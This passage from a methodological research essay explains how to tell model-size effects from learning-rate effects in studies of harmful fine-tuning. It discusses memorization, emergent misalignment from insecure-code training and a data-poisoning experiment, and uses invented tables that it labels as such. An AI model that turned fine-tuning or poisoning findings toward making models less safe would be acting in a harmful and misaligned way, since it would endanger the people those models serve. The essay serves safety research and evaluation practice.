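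The essay experiments in *TRAP* illustrate all three. For users who apply one rate to every size, the 1-billion-parameter model, the largest tested, is the riskiest. It is probably also the riskiest in the worst case over the three shared rates, because memorization rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 sweeps and this model memorized the most at the highest shared rate. It remains unclear whether larger models are inherently more prone to memorize, because the order reversed after a tenfold cut in the rate and nobody has reported results for a fourfold cut.

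### Reading a grid of sizes and learning rates

A researcher can address all of these claims at once by training every model size at every learning rate, with the same data and number of steps. The results are easiest to read as a plot of harm against the logarithm of the learning rate, with one curve per size. On that axis, multiplying every rate by a constant moves a curve sideways without changing its shape.

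If the large model's curve lands on the small model's after a sideways shift, the small model can reach every level of harm that the large one does, at a rate higher by a constant factor. The size trend at a fixed rate was then a learning-rate effect, as in the first invented example, where harm depended only on rate times width. If the curves still differ in height or shape, something else about size matters. These invented results show the second case:

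| Learning rate | Width 1024 | Width 2048 | Width 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 2e-5 | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| 4e-5 | 22% | 50% | 80% |
| 8e-5 | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| 1.6e-4 | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| 3.2e-4 | 30% | 15% | 5% |

Testing only at 2e-5 would show harm rising steeply with width, from 10% to 62%. Testing only at 1.6e-4 would show the opposite. In the full grid, the learning rate that causes the most harm halves with each doubling of width, from 1.6e-4 to 8e-5 to 4e-5, which shifts the harm curve sideways. But the peak also rises, from 45% to 60% to 80%, so no learning rate can make the narrowest model as harmful as the widest is at its peak. Harm also differs below the peak. At half of its own peak rate, the narrowest model shows 40% harm, the middle one 50% and the widest 62%.

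The widest model here reaches its peak at a quarter of the learning rate the narrowest one needs. This difference is worth reporting even if the peaks turn out to be equal, because it matters to people who consider the response to each training step a real risk.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) reports results across a grid of model sizes and learning rates, though for memorization rather than harm. They trained language models of several sizes on Wikipedia text and counted the passes over the data each model needed before its top prediction for the next token was right 90% of the time. As the learning rate increased, the number of passes fell and then rose. Larger models needed fewer passes at any given rate, and their counts usually depended less on the rate.

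A sideways shift cannot produce this pattern. If the large model had the same curve shifted toward lower rates, it would be past its own best rate at the small model's best rate and would need more repetitions than the small model, but it needed fewer. The same reasoning gives a test for safety experiments that takes little compute, which is to train the large model at the rate where the small model's harm peaks. More harm from the large model at that rate would rule out a pure shift to lower rates. Less harm would be inconclusive, because the rate could be too high for the large model, as 1.6e-4 is for the widest model in the invented table. This test can't be applied to the essay experiments in *TRAP*, because memorization was generally still rising at the highest shared rate.

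Comparing models over a grid of learning rates can still mislead in several ways. If the rates are widely spaced, the grid can miss a shift in the best learning rate as small as the one the Thinking Machines formula predicts for Llama. If the measure has a ceiling, two models can reach the same peak even though they would otherwise differ. A higher peak may also only mean that a larger model writes more convincing answers, so refusals and answer quality need separate curves.

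Training length also affects the comparison. By testing saved checkpoints, researchers can see whether a small model catches up when it trains for longer. If it does, that would suggest it becomes harmful more slowly, rather than that there is a limit on how harmful it can become.

### Differences that a sweep does not remove

Models of different sizes also differ in ways that no learning rate can equalize:

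| Difference | Why it matters | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter share | LoRA at a fixed rank trains a smaller share of a wider model | Repeating the test at several ranks |
| Depth | Small changes in many layers can add up | Models with equal width and different depth |
| Expert layers | Each token uses only some of the weights | A separate comparison of models without experts |
| Pretraining length | Catastrophic overtraining can make a model easier to damage | Saved checkpoints from different points in pretraining |
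| Distillation | A developer may train only the small models to imitate a larger one | A family whose models all had the same kind of training |
| Starting alignment | A safer model has more safety to lose | Tests before fine-tuning and a control with harmless data |

Expert layers even make it unclear which model is larger. Schreiber and Goldstein ranked models by total parameters, reasoning that weights not used for a given token might still influence the effects of fine-tuning. Their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models use only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so ranking by active parameters would put them below the 4-billion-parameter model.

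In the same study, models that were better aligned at first lost more alignment during training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after controlling for size. But starting alignment did not predict the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Better-aligned models may therefore lose more in any fine-tuning, and if a study reports only the drop from the starting score, readers could mistake this for a particular vulnerability to harmful data. Including a control model fine-tuned on harmless data guards against that error.

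Comparing models within one family removes some differences other than size. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of methods for altering models' internal states, takes this approach because comparisons across families mix size with training data, architecture and tokenization. Tokenization also affects comparisons at equal loss, since loss per token isn't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

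### What to report before claiming a size trend

Safety researchers rarely publish enough results to separate the effect of model size from that of learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that they usually run each fine-tuning experiment once, at one fixed setting, and have generally not studied the effect of the learning rate or the optimizer. Even the effect of training length is uncertain. One earlier study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while another found that harm generally increased with more epochs.

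A single number for the learning rate is not enough to compare training runs, because the schedule also affects the total size of the updates. For its longer runs, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which presents a method for preventing emergent misalignment, replaced a rate that fell linearly from 7.5e-5 to zero with a constant 3.75e-5. The constant rate was set at half the original starting rate to keep the total size of the updates in the first epoch roughly the same. Listing only the starting rates would make the two treatments appear to differ by a factor of two.

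Number formats can also affect the comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues found that many weights did not change during training because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, was too coarse to register small updates. Neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 and about 0.00006 apart near 0.01, so rounding erases a step of 4e-5 at the larger weight but not at the smaller one. Wider models tend to have smaller weights, so rounding could strengthen the effect of width unless the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

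Before claiming that susceptibility changes with size, a paper should report at least:

- **The claim.** Whether it concerns common practice, a determined attacker or a property of the model, and what the comparison holds equal as a result.
- **The treatment for each model.** The learning rate and the rule behind it, the schedule, optimizer, weight decay, batch size, number of steps and number format, along with the rank and α for LoRA.
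- **The models.** Width, depth, total and active parameters, and any known differences in pretraining or distillation, with the trend shown separately for each family.
- **Results before and after fine-tuning.** Training loss, task skill, refusals, answer quality and coherence for every size, including a control trained on harmless data.
- **Variation between runs.** Results for at least two or three random seeds, because a single run cannot separate a size effect from chance.
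- **A test of the learning rate.** At a minimum, results for the smallest and largest models of a family at three rates, and a wider sweep if harm is still rising at the highest one.

If researchers can't run even three learning rates, they can rerun only the largest model at a lower rate, a kind of test that would also suit the data-poisoning experiment by Bowen and colleagues. Dividing the shared rate by the ratio of the largest model's width to the smallest's gives the biggest correction that the theory of width supports. If the largest model still shows more harm than the smallest, and harm rises with the learning rate over that range, the predicted effect of width is too small to explain the whole trend. If the difference disappears, they need the full grid to find out why.
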